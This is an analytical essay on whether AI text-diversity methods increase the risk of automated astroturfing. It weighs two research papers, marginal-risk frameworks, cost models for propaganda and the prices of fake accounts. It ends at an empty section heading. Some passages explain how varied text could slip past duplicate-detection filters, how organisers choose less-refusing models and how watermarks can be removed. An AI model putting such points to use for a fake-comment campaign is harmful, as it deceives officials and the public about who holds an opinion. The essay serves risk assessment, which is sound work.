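# Does more varied AI text raise the risk of automated astroturfing?

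## The dispute over varied text and fake comments

Astroturfing is the practice of passing off an organised campaign as the spontaneous opinion of many independent people. The word comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, and plays on the term "grassroots". Astroturfing long took a lot of labour, because someone had to write many different letters or send copies of one and hope that nobody compared them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do the writing, but they repeat themselves, which makes them less useful for astroturfing. If a single model is asked for a hundred reader comments on a news story, many will make the same point in much the same tone. Researchers are trying to make the output more varied, mostly for reasons unrelated to fake comments, and they disagree about whether more varied output would help the people who run fake campaigns.

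Two papers on comment generation take opposing views of the risk. In *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues at the University of Oxford and BBC Research & Development trained models on Reddit users' comments on news articles. They got more variety by having the model settle the gist of a comment before writing it. In their impact statement, they acknowledge that people could use such models to post fake comments automatically, to manipulate opinion or run scams. But they argue that the method "does not fundamentally increase the risk of fake user engagement generation", because the best language models are already very good at it.

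In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Pennsylvania State University and the University of Sheffield, varied AI-written YouTube comments by dividing a thread among models from several companies and giving each a topic or attitude to write from. They describe a "dual-use concern" that techniques for making comment threads more diverse and realistic could also help malicious actors inflate engagement, shape public opinion or spread disinformation. They also worry that an operator would not need an existing discussion to imitate, because their approach worked on newer videos when a model proposed the topics with no human comments to draw on.

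Each group's statement is a judgement it did not test. The experiments in the two papers examine the variety and quality of the comments, but not what happens after someone posts them.

The statements do not quite contradict each other. Ahmed and colleagues compare their method with what models can already do, so their claim is about marginal risk, the risk that a new technology adds to existing tools. Tripto and colleagues describe a possible misuse without making that comparison, and a technique can be open to misuse yet add very little risk. The remaining disagreement is about what fake campaigns currently lack. If they lack passable individual comments, current models have largely solved the problem and extra variety hardly matters. But if they lack a set of comments that still seems genuine when read side by side, a model's skill at writing one comment does not settle whether more variety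 adds risk.

In the Oxford and BBC paper, Ahmed and colleagues' reassurance is in some tension with their premise that current models, including popular commercial ones, lack meaningful diversity. The reassurance holds only if fake engagement does not depend on variety or operators have other ways of getting it. Both are plausible, but the impact statement argues for neither. The method is easy to adopt because it needs only a changed prompt and two sampling settings, and the group released code that adds it to any model a company sells access to. But an operator might well discover such a simple method without the paper.

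### What counts as fake

Definitions of astroturfing differ somewhat in scope. A 2021 report by the New York Attorney General's office on fake comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, describes it as "disguising an orchestrated, paid campaign as a grassroots effort" (quoted in HuffPost). *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation* (Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle, 2021) defines the practice partly by its tools, which are websites, social bots and "sock puppets", accounts that one person runs under other names. *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) includes any manipulation of authenticity that makes an organisation's communication seem sincere, which arguably covers much ordinary marketing. Payment seems the wrong test, since a volunteer with a script could run the same scheme for free, and tools are a poor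 test because they change.

The false crowd is the more constant feature of astroturfing. *When Detection Fails* (2025) points out that this separates astroturfing from disinformation, since the opinion need not be false. Comments from a thousand invented residents may give good reasons for opposing a bad planning decision. The deception concerns how many people hold the opinion and who they are, or, in the terms of *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023), the "who" and "why" of the communication. Fact-checking each comment would therefore not reveal it.

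Fake engagement is a broader category than astroturfing. It covers comments, reviews, votes or replies that do not come from the people they appear to come from. Platforms define it somewhat differently. YouTube's *Fake engagement policy* forbids anything that artificially increases views, likes, comments or other counts, and treats engagement as legitimate when a human user's main intent is to interact authentically with the content. Because that test depends on motive, someone who posts praise purely for money fails it, even if the name on the comment is correct. A bot that posts scam links under strangers' videos also produces fake engagement, but it is not astroturfing because it does not fake public opinion.

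Some fake comments carry invented names, and others carry the names of real people who know nothing about them. In the FCC's 2017 consultation on net neutrality (the rules that stop internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic), one college student sent 7.7 million comments supporting the rules under names and addresses made up by software, HuffPost reports. On the other side of the consultation, contractors for a broadband industry group fabricated comments under the names of real consumers without their consent, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

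Some real people knowingly sign text that a machine wrote. Their comments are harder to classify, and a single campaign can mix them with comments sent in people's names without their knowledge. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times story from 2026, describes more than 20,000 messages opposing a plan to phase out gas appliances in Southern California. They came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing advocacy letters, though it is unclear how the campaign used AI. The air quality agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two had sent a message and three knew nothing about one, but five replies are too few to show which was typical.

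Varied text has a different effect in each of these situations. If a campaign borrows real names, a phone call to the supposed author exposes the fraud, however well the comment is written. If it invents people, there is nobody to call, so the deception depends on the text and the account. If the signers are willing, their opinions may be sincere, and variety hides the organiser. An official who receives 20,000 copies of a form letter can see that it is a campaign and weigh it as one, whereas 20,000 different letters suggest that many people wrote independently.

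### How a model comes to repeat itself

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random selection, called sampling, is why the same prompt can produce different comments.

Temperature is the setting that makes less likely tokens more or less frequent. The model produces a raw score z for each candidate, and the software divides the scores by the temperature t before turning them into probabilities:

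pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / t)

Suppose a comment begins "This new fee is" and the only candidates for the next word are "unfair", "ridiculous" and "regressive", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, "unfair" rises to 87%. At 2, it falls to 51% and "regressive" rises to 19%.

All three words still lead to a complaint about the fee, which illustrates the problem with using temperature to get variety. Ahmed and colleagues argue that temperature acts on each token separately, while the gist of a comment is spread over many tokens, so most of the added randomness changes only the phrasing. They also note that higher temperatures eventually make the text incoherent. The model has to continue from each odd token it produces, and odd tokens accumulate. They propose using a high temperature for a short statement of the gist and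 a lower one for the comment itself. Tripto and colleagues also found that changing a single model's sampling settings added little variety.

The models that most people use are more repetitive than the base models they are built from. A base model has learned to continue text of every kind, written by all sorts of people. Developers then apply instruction tuning, which trains the model to follow requests and to answer in ways people like. Ahmed and colleagues describe the collapse of diversity after this step as widely observed, but they don't explain it.

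The mathematics of the training suggests at least one cause. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The ideal result gives each answer y a probability proportional to

p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where p₀ is the probability before this training, r is a score for how much people like the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, which is a common choice, an answer that scores only 0.3 higher than another becomes about 20 times likelier relative to it than before. Mild preferences among raters can turn into large differences in what the model writes. Somebody who wants one good answer will hardly notice, but somebody who wants a thousand comments from a thousand apparent strangers will.

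### Wording, meaning and voice

"More varied" can mean varied in wording, meaning or voice. Take an invented comment on a fee for gas water heaters: "This fee will hurt families on tight budgets." Varying the wording might give "Households with little to spare will suffer under this charge", which makes the same argument. Varying the meaning might give "The grid cannot carry that many electric heaters", which makes a new argument in the same sober tone. Varying the voice might give "so im paying extra for hot water now?? have they SEEN my grocery bill", which makes the first argument but sounds like a different person.

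The two research groups measure slightly different things. Ahmed and colleagues' main measure tracks meaning. Tripto and colleagues score meaning and wording, along with features such as emotion, formality, humour and sarcasm. Together these come close to measuring voice, though they don't capture everything that makes a writer recognisable. A method could score well on Ahmed and colleagues' measure and still produce a crowd whose members all write in the same polite, educated style.

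Older fake campaigns varied little except their wording. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) reported that the fake comments in the FCC case followed a standard pattern with synonyms swapped in, and predicted that comments from a language model would be harder to identify as coordinated. The prediction is reasonable, but it compares a language model with a template. An ordinary chatbot can already reword a sentence more freely than a synonym list can. The dispute over diversity methods is about how much risk is added when a chatbot also varies its arguments and manner, which a comparison with templates cannot measure.

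### The five steps of a campaign

Writing convincing comments is only the first of five steps an organiser has to complete to change anything: text, identity, posting, reach and effect. More varied output directly changes only the text, but any uplift, meaning a measurable gain over existing tools, has to show up in a later step.

Identity means the accounts or names that the comments appear under. A diversity method doesn't supply phone numbers, postal addresses or account histories, although distinct voices may help a set of accounts look like separate people. Posting means getting the comments onto a site or into an official record and keeping them there. Repetition makes this harder. YouTube's *Spam Policy* prohibits high-volume, repetitive or deceptive comments, such as "identical or similar" messages posted across hundreds of videos. Varied comments from a fake crowd would still break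 the rule because they are deceptive, but a moderator who looks for near-copies would find fewer of them. Varying the text doesn't hide that accounts share a server or all post within the same ten minutes.

Reach is whether anybody sees the comments. A comment at the bottom of a long thread may stay up for years without being read. Reach can work differently in a public consultation, where officials may simply count submissions. Effect is whether seeing the comments or the count changes what people think or decide, and it is the hardest step to observe. The California air board rejected the gas appliance plan after the flood of emails, but Government Technology reports that a federal prosecutor had also warned the board of a legal challenge. The vote alone cannot show which mattered more.

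Improving one step of an astroturfing campaign helps only if that step was limiting the campaign. An organiser might have 200 usable accounts, each good for one comment, and a model that can already write 500 acceptable comments. A model that can write 10,000 would not help, because the organiser could still post only 200. But if moderators were removing half of those 200 for resembling one another, and more varied text reduced removals to a tenth of the comments, 180 would survive instead of 100. The judgement of Ahmed and colleagues fits the first situation, and the worry of Tripto and colleagues fits the second.

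## How researchers judge marginal risk

To decide whether varied text would help a fake campaign, it is necessary to know what organisers can already do and how well platforms and officials cope with it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for working through questions of this kind. They wrote it for a dispute about open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Some researchers feared that open models would help scammers, hackers and propagandists. Others pointed out that much of the dangerous material was already on the web. Kapoor and colleagues adapted six steps from the way computer security specialists analyse threats:

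1. Threat: name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, who would do it and with what resources.
2. Existing risk: establish how much of this harm already happens without the new tool.
3. Existing defences: describe the technical and legal protections in place and how well they work.
4. Evidence of added risk: show that the tool does more than duplicate what people already have, or that it gets past defences that now hold.
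5. Ease of defending: consider how defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the new tool themselves.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: state what the judgement takes for granted, such as how fast models will improve.

The method can lead to quite different conclusions about tools that sound equally alarming. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to software that searches for security flaws and to sexual images of real people made without their consent. Attackers have had automated flaw-finders for years, and defenders can run the new models on their own systems, so the group judged the added risk of open models to be low. They judged it to be considerable for the images because people with little skill could use open models to depict a specific person, the safeguards were easy to remove, and there were already victims.

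The group also scored seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found only the study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material complete. Of the other six, four offered no evidence of added risk and two offered only some. An incomplete study cannot show on its own that open models increase the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues stress that the gap does not make it wrong.

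Kapoor and colleagues' entry on disinformation is the closest to fake comments. It assesses a 2023 paper by Micah Musser on what propaganda costs when language models write it. They found that Musser identified the threat clearly, stated the main assumptions and gave evidence that models make the writing cheaper, but did not assess whether propagandists want more text, whether the text works on real audiences or whether it would get past existing defences. Musser also left out the cost of distribution, such as maintaining profiles and avoiding moderators, which Kapoor and colleagues expect to be higher than the cost of writing. The paper considered how propagandists might avoid monitoring by the companies that run the models, but not what social media platforms could do, such as watching how accounts behave and connect.

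Researchers studying varied text could easily repeat this mistake by assuming that better text improves the campaign, because improvements in text are fairly easy to measure.

### The claim about varied text, step by step

The impact statement in *Intent Factored Generation* is a short note in a paper about something else, so it would be unfair to expect a full risk assessment. The six steps still help identify the basis for its reassurance.

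Ahmed and colleagues name automatic fake comments as a misuse, for manipulating opinion and running scams. They don't say who would do it or with what resources, though the added risk from varied text depends on this. A scammer who wants a click needs one plausible comment under each video and gains little from variety, unless a filter looks for copies. A lobbying firm that sends 5,000 comments to one agency gains more, because the comments need to look genuine when read together.

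Their remark that the best models are already very good at fake engagement only partly covers existing risk, because it describes the tools but not how much fake engagement there is or how much harm it does. Kapoor and colleagues similarly criticised Musser for giving numbers of posts without examining their effect on society.

Ahmed and colleagues do not discuss existing defences, which is probably the most important omission for this claim. Variety would help an organiser mainly by evading checks for repeated or similar text. If platforms and agencies depend on those checks, more varied text weakens a protection that might still catch an ordinary chatbot's output. It makes very little difference if they catch most campaigns by examining accounts and the timing of posts.

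The group's evidence on added risk is an inference from what current models can do. A direct test would use two sets of accounts with the same histories and posting schedule, one posting plainly generated comments and the other posting varied ones. It would compare their survival rates, meaning the share of fake comments that stay up or that officials count as genuine.

It is also unclear how easily platforms and agencies could defend against more varied AI text. Platforms could rely less on text and more on account behaviour, or use the same methods to produce varied examples for training their filters. A small public agency that reads submissions by hand would probably have fewer options. The word "fundamentally" in Ahmed and colleagues' claim leaves room for some increase in risk, but they do not say how much. Their argument also depends on the unstated assumption that the quality of individual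 comments was what limited fake campaigns.

Ahmed and colleagues therefore answer parts of the first two steps and leave the other four mostly open. Their conclusion could still be right. Tripto and colleagues, on the other side of the question, did not measure survival either.

Even if the method were proven to increase risk, that would not show that the Oxford group should have withheld it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot weigh risks against benefits, and the method does have benefits. In one test in *Intent Factored Generation*, a coding model solved 55 of 182 problems within ten attempts with the method and 48 without it.

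### Four baselines

Marginal risk has to be measured against a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with absolute risk, which is the total amount of risk and is usually harder to measure. The paper's examples of baselines for AI models are human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, a company's own previous model and a competitor's model. For fake comments, the natural baselines are human writers, fill-in templates, one current model used without special prompting, and current models that an operator combines or prompts for variety. The same method of diversifying text can appear to add a lot of risk or very little, depending on which of these it replaces.

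Suppose a campaign needs 1,000 comments for a public consultation. Tripto and colleagues found that genuine comment threads were more varied in meaning, wording and manner than any of their AI-written sets. By that comparison, AI would offer the organiser lower cost and greater speed, but not more variety. However, genuine threads have many authors, whereas an astroturfer's realistic alternative is a few paid staff, who might well run out of fresh arguments and voices long before the thousandth comment. AI-written comments could be more varied than those from such a team.

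Templates are a much weaker baseline than an ordinary chatbot. A template with ten slots and four synonyms for each slot yields 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, different comments, but they all make the same argument in the same order. Most of a diversity method's apparent gain over templates comes simply from using a chatbot.

If the baseline is one current model used plainly, the comparison shows how much the new method adds. Both research groups report clear gains in variety over this baseline. Tripto and colleagues' worry is most plausible with this baseline, provided that campaigns are detected by their repetition.

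The gains shrink when the operator already varies the prompts. Tripto and colleagues prompted a single model with a different topic or attitude for each batch of comments. The results were about as varied in meaning and wording as those from several models prompted in the same way, though using several models did add variety in traits such as emotion, humour and sarcasm. An operator can vary prompts without any research, for example by asking a chatbot for an angry complaint from a landlord and then a joke from a student. A new method for varying the meaning of comments may add almost nothing to what such an operator can already do. This comparison is the one most favourable to Ahmed and colleagues.

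However, operators do not always do everything they could. If most of them use a model without special techniques, a free and simple tool could change their behaviour without making anything newly possible. Williams and colleagues note that an AI company may think weakening its safeguards adds no risk when a similar model is already available without them, but some risks grow with the number of people using such models. They also note that two models with different strengths might do more harm together than either could alone. Testing each model separately could therefore underestimate the risk from fake comments written by a mix of models.

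The right baseline depends on the decision. A researcher deciding whether to publish a method should compare it with what operators would otherwise do, which is probably a mixture of plain use and prompting for variety. A regulator who wants to know how much AI has changed public consultations needs a baseline without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses that kind of baseline. The first step is to estimate each part of a harmful scenario as it would be without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert advice. The second is to estimate how much the models add.

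In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing open models with existing tools and closed models, and agree that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible. But they report that most current evaluations still don't make these comparisons systematically. Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI jointly published the framework about two years after Kapoor and colleagues made much the same complaint.

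### When the baseline keeps moving

The main objection to marginal risk is that many small increases can add up while each one looks negligible. Suppose 20% of a campaign's fake comments survive moderation, and ten successive methods each raise the survival rate by a tenth of its current value. The first method raises it to 22%, the second to 24.2%, and the tenth to about 52%. An assessor who compares each method only with the one before sees gains of between two and five percentage points and might approve all ten, although together they raise the rate about 32 points above where it started.

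*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 conference paper, describes this problem for AI models generally. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Under a post-AI baseline, each new model may seem safe even as the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and adds that developers have no shared baseline, which makes a gradual rise harder to notice. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk. It places particular emphasis on open models because nobody can withdraw them after release. A published prompting method can't be withdrawn either.

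Several contributors can also each be unnecessary to an outcome they produce together. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post about much larger dangers, gives an example with three developers of superintelligent AI. The chance of catastrophe is 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third appears to add less than three percentage points. The figures are illustrative, but the same problem arises with fake comments. If ten research groups publish ways to vary text, each can correctly say that operators would have managed without its paper. The commenter acknowledges that such a calculation ignores the possibility of the parties coordinating.

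The reasoning of Ahmed and colleagues resembles clauses in AI companies' safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of thirteen organisations with such frameworks referred in some way to marginal risk relative to competitors. OpenAI, for example, allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer had a highly capable model without comparable protections, provided the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably check a rival's capabilities and safeguards. They also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The comparison with Ahmed and colleagues is imperfect because they were publishing a method and had no safeguard to weaken, but both arguments rely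 on what others have already made possible.

The objection is weaker where something other than text limits the harm. An organiser who has run out of usable accounts cannot post more comments, however many diversity methods appear. Defences can also improve over the same period. A series of small gains can still matter, and comparing each method only with its predecessor would miss their combined effect, but the objection is not evidence that fake comments are becoming harder to stop.

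One reply is to fix the reference date. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, notes that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when first assessing a model's risk before safeguards. A fixed date prevents what the Forum calls "risk creep". But the Forum also notes that a strict developer may fall behind less careful rivals, and that threats can change for reasons unrelated to AI. The date also has to suit the misuse being assessed. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and could already write a passable fake comment, so a 2023 baseline would hide much of the change since the days when fake comments were written from templates.

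Another reply is to keep the individual comparisons and add a periodic review of the total risk. Tse and colleagues recommend this for open models. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, which says that small increases in risk can compound across releases. They want developers to check periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

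Cumulative review seems the better approach for varied text, but it is unclear who would carry it out. No single company releases all the prompts, sampling methods and model combinations that make comments more varied, and a university group can assess only its own contribution. A platform could repeat the same test each year, using the same accounts and current generation methods, and record how many comments its moderators missed. An agency that runs consultations could do something similar with invented submissions.

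### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks cover influence operations unevenly. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a category of serious risk. In April 2025 the company stopped tracking it and said it would instead address the problem through rules on how its models behave and how people may use them, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse.

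The older approach would have revealed little about fake crowds anyway. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, an essay on a personal website, examines how OpenAI rated persuasion for GPT-4o, a model it released in 2024. OpenAI compared AI-generated messages with human-written and human-spoken ones, measured the effects immediately and a week later, and concluded that the model "marginally" crossed the threshold from low to medium risk. This test used a human baseline and measured how well a message persuades. Astroturfing can work by making many people appear to agree, even if no single comment is especially persuasive. A model could therefore score no better than a human writer on OpenAI's test and still produce a far more convincing fake crowd.

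Persuasion is also missing from the risk areas on which developers broadly agree. The Frontier Model Forum lists these areas as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour by AI systems. It reserves the frameworks mainly for risks that a model clearly increases, that could cause severe harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage, and that could happen suddenly or be irreversible. Few fake comment campaigns would meet that standard. Their absence from the list is therefore weak evidence about whether AI adds to the risk of astroturfing, because that risk could grow a good deal and still fall short of catastrophe.

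Some developers do include manipulation. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Tse and colleagues include large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation among the "red lines" that should stop the release of an open model. They argue that open models make such campaigns cheaper and extend their reach, partly because users can remove any watermark or label identifying text as AI-generated. Their concern about detection is reasonable, but they do not measure how much removing these marks would help a campaign, or whether more varied text would help it further.

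All of these frameworks may miss a diversity method, because developers apply them to models and an outsider can publish a new prompt long after a model's release. Developers could partly address this by using known diversity prompts when they test what a model can do. For open models, Tse and colleagues already recommend judging a release by what a well-resourced outsider could get the model to do, which could include writing a few hundred comments that seem to come from unrelated people.

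## What text costs in an astroturfing campaign

How much the organisers of fake campaigns gain from cheaper text depends on their other costs. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates only the cost of writing short social media posts. Kapoor and colleagues criticised the paper for leaving out distribution, but its formula is still useful for working out which costs could fall if the text were more varied.

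### Musser's cost model

When a campaign employs writers, each post costs the hourly wage divided by the number of posts a writer produces in an hour. Musser took both figures from job advertisements and press reports about Russian propaganda outfits. Wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour, so a post could cost from 6 cents to $1.91, with an average of 44 cents.

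In Musser's alternative, a language model drafts the posts and a person approves, lightly edits or rejects each one. This adds three quantities. The speed-up α is how many times faster a person can prompt for and review a draft than write a post. The inference cost IC is the price of generating one draft. The usable share p is the proportion of drafts that are good enough to post. Each usable post then costs

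(w / (αL) + IC) / p

The part in brackets is the cost of generating and checking one draft. Dividing by p adds the cost of the drafts that the reviewer rejects.

At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a writer earns $5.47 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour, reviewing a draft is six times as fast as writing a post, and generating a draft costs about one cent. A human-written post then costs 36 cents, and a model's draft costs about 7 cents to generate and review. If three quarters of the drafts are usable, each usable post costs 9.4 cents. The model would save money if more than about 19% of its drafts were usable. Musser drew random values from the full ranges 10,000 times and got an average break-even point of 25%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%.

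Musser estimated that a model with a usable share of 75% would save about $3 million over a campaign of 10 million posts, roughly two thirds of the writing cost. The interval is wide, from $430,000 to $9.4 million, because the inputs are so uncertain. For example, the range for α comes from studies of programmers using code-writing tools.

These prices are out of date. The most expensive commercial model in Musser's analysis was GPT-4, at about a quarter of a cent for a 40-token post. A year later, *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) estimated that producing ten news articles a day for a month with Google's Gemini would cost 30 cents, or a tenth of a cent per article. A Chinese content service would have charged around $4,500 for the same number of articles. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025)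 describes smaller models that match the performance of earlier, larger ones at up to 30 times lower inference cost.

Cheaper generation saves little while a person still checks every draft. In the midpoint example, free generation would lower the cost of a usable post only from 9.4 to 8.1 cents, because most of the money pays for the reviewer. Skipping the review saves far more. Musser thought that most operators in 2023 would keep a reviewer, except in campaigns where the quality of individual posts did not matter. Models have become much more reliable since then, and an organiser who posts a model's comments unread pays a fraction of a cent for each.

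Refusals can also lower the usable share. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models to write posts supporting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. Compliance ranged from 9% to 91% across the models, so an organiser can avoid most refusals by choosing a model that complies more often. Models have less reason to refuse an ordinary complaint about a local fee, although many of the safer models in the test also avoided writing harmless political posts.

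### Where repetition adds to the cost

Musser's formula assumes that the same share of drafts is usable throughout a campaign, but whether a draft is usable depends partly on the comments already accepted. Suppose 75% of drafts are usable on their own, but two thirds of those closely repeat another comment. The usable share falls to 25%, and at Musser's midpoints the cost of a usable comment triples, from 9.4 to 28 cents. A method that removed all the repetition would save about 19 cents a comment, or $190 on a campaign of 1,000 comments.

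Repetition also exposes the organiser to more monitoring. A company that runs a model can watch for suspicious requests and ban the user, and it has three times as many chances to do so if the organiser requests three times as many drafts. Musser assumed that each ban would take up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time. Monitoring is less of a threat when the organiser can download an open model instead. If the company's model had a usable share of 75% and an open one managed 70%, monitoring could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of 10 million posts, far less than the $3 million saving.

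It is cheaper to have a program compare the drafts and discard near-copies before anybody reads them. The organiser then pays only to generate the duplicates, which in this example would add about a quarter of a cent to each usable comment, at a tenth of a cent per draft. A diversity method therefore saves very little money on text. It could still help with a very large crowd, because a filter cannot supply arguments or voices that the model never produces.

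Musser did not count variety as a saving either. Human propagandists often paste the same text many times, and Musser argued that the figures for their hourly output already reflect this. But investigators also use copied text to identify coordinated accounts. Musser therefore treated a model's less repetitive writing as an improvement in quality, which the cost comparison leaves out. A footnote in *How much money could large language models save propagandists*, Musser's summary for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adds that such writing may be harder to detect. If so, the benefit of variety would be that more comments survive.

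### A worked illustration

To use invented figures, suppose an organiser spends $1 on each posted comment, with 5 cents going to the text and 95 cents to everything else, such as accounts and staff. Even if the text were free, the organiser would save only 5%.

Now suppose that 40% of the comments survive moderation. The cost of each surviving comment is the cost of a posted one divided by the survival rate:

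$1.00 / 0.40 = $2.50

If more varied text raised the survival rate from 40% to 50%, the cost would fall by 20%, to $2.00. A rise to only about 42% would save the organiser as much as getting the text for free.

If more varied text left survival unchanged but made each surviving comment 25% more effective, the organiser would pay 20% less for the same effect. With text at 5% of the cost, more varied text can produce a large uplift only by improving the comments' survival or effect.

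That conclusion depends on text being a small part of the cost. If text made up half the cost, making it free would save 50%, and the survival rate would have to double to 80% to save as much. Whether 5% is a realistic share depends largely on the price of accounts and how many comments each account can post.

### What fake accounts cost

Many platforms text a code to each new user to check that the account is linked to a phone number. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell these verifications. In December 2025, the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index that tracks their prices for more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. It was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards cost more and buyers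 have to show photo ID.

Prices also vary by platform, with global averages of about 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for X and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). Demand can raise prices. In the 30 days before national elections, they rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, where a visible phone number shows which country an account comes from. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an organiser can use an account registered in another country.

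List prices understate the cost of a working account. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If the buyer has to pay for failures, a working account from the first provider costs over four times as much at the same list price. Accounts may also not last long. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a report for a NATO-accredited research centre, bought fake engagement on seven platforms. Five weeks later, on average, about half the accounts that supplied it were gone, up from 13% in the 2024 test.

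The table combines the US verification price with the text costs from Musser's midpoints and the 2024 price of a tenth of a cent. It leaves out what real campaigns spend on staff and replacement accounts, so text would make up a smaller share of their spending than the table shows.

| How the organiser gets the text | Text cost per comment | Text share, one comment per account | Text share, 20 comments per account |
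|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes it | 36 cents | 58% | 97% |
| A model drafts it and a person reviews it | 9.4 cents | 27% | 88% |
| A model writes it and nobody reviews it | 0.1 cents | 0.4% | 7% |

On these figures, human writing costs more than the account, even if the organiser uses a new account for every comment. Text is a trivial expense only when nobody reviews it, and 5% is a reasonable figure for that kind of campaign. Most of the possible saving therefore comes from using an ordinary chatbot and posting its output without review. A diversity method cannot repeat that saving, which supports the view of Ahmed and colleagues on the cost of writing.

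Organisers can also buy the whole service. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which €10 bought about 200 fake comments, or 5 cents each. In late 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid €121 for 17,442 comments on their own test adverts, or 0.7 cents each. Over-delivery lowered that average, since the team received more than three times as many Instagram comments as it had ordered. Even so, a seller could hardly pay a person to write each comment at such prices.

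### Distribution as the bottleneck

Some writers conclude that better text will not help much because producing it was never the hard part. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, a summary of an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI gives bad actors "a cost reduction, not new capabilities" and that distribution has always been the bottleneck. *Political Disinformation and AI* points out that a propagandist needs fake accounts to post the material and others to boost it.

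Raterink (2021) applied the argument to automated astroturfing in the Tech Policy Press article *Assessing the risks of language model "deepfakes" to democracy*. Platforms limit how fast anyone can create accounts, use tests to block bots and monitor how messages spread, and better writing doesn't get around any of these measures. Maintaining a network of fake accounts would also be expensive and risky. Raterink noted that verified influencers and media figures had spread most of the misleading content around the 2020 US election, so a malicious actor might do better to pay "talking heads". Raterink also listed poor access to models and unreliable text as obstacles. Those two have largely disappeared, but the argument about platforms doesn't depend on them.

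Some parts of distribution limit a campaign more than others. The Cambridge prices suggest that buying accounts is a minor obstacle in most countries, although keeping them is harder. A new account with no followers can have trouble finding an audience, but a comment under a popular post can reach that post's readers, and a response to a public consultation goes straight to the officials. The argument that distribution is the bottleneck is therefore stronger for a fake news page that needs readers than for fake comments.

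In Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs*, Nathan Lambert accepts most of the argument but draws a different conclusion. Lambert writes that disinformation was already cheap to produce and that distributing it was harder. But platforms filter posts partly by their text, and an operator could train a model to write posts that pass. Better text would then make distribution easier, which fits the worry of Tripto and colleagues. Lambert expected platforms that rely on checking content, such as Bluesky and Twitter, to be most affected, and Meta to be less affected because it has more sophisticated user authentication.

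The results of Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues only partly fit that forecast. Four weeks after they bought fake engagement, all of it was still up on Bluesky, but so was 79% on Facebook and 84% on Instagram, compared with only 43% on X (formerly Twitter). The purchases included likes, views and followers as well as comments, so these figures are weak evidence about text filters. Measuring how varied text affects detection would require separate experiments.

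### Agents that run the accounts

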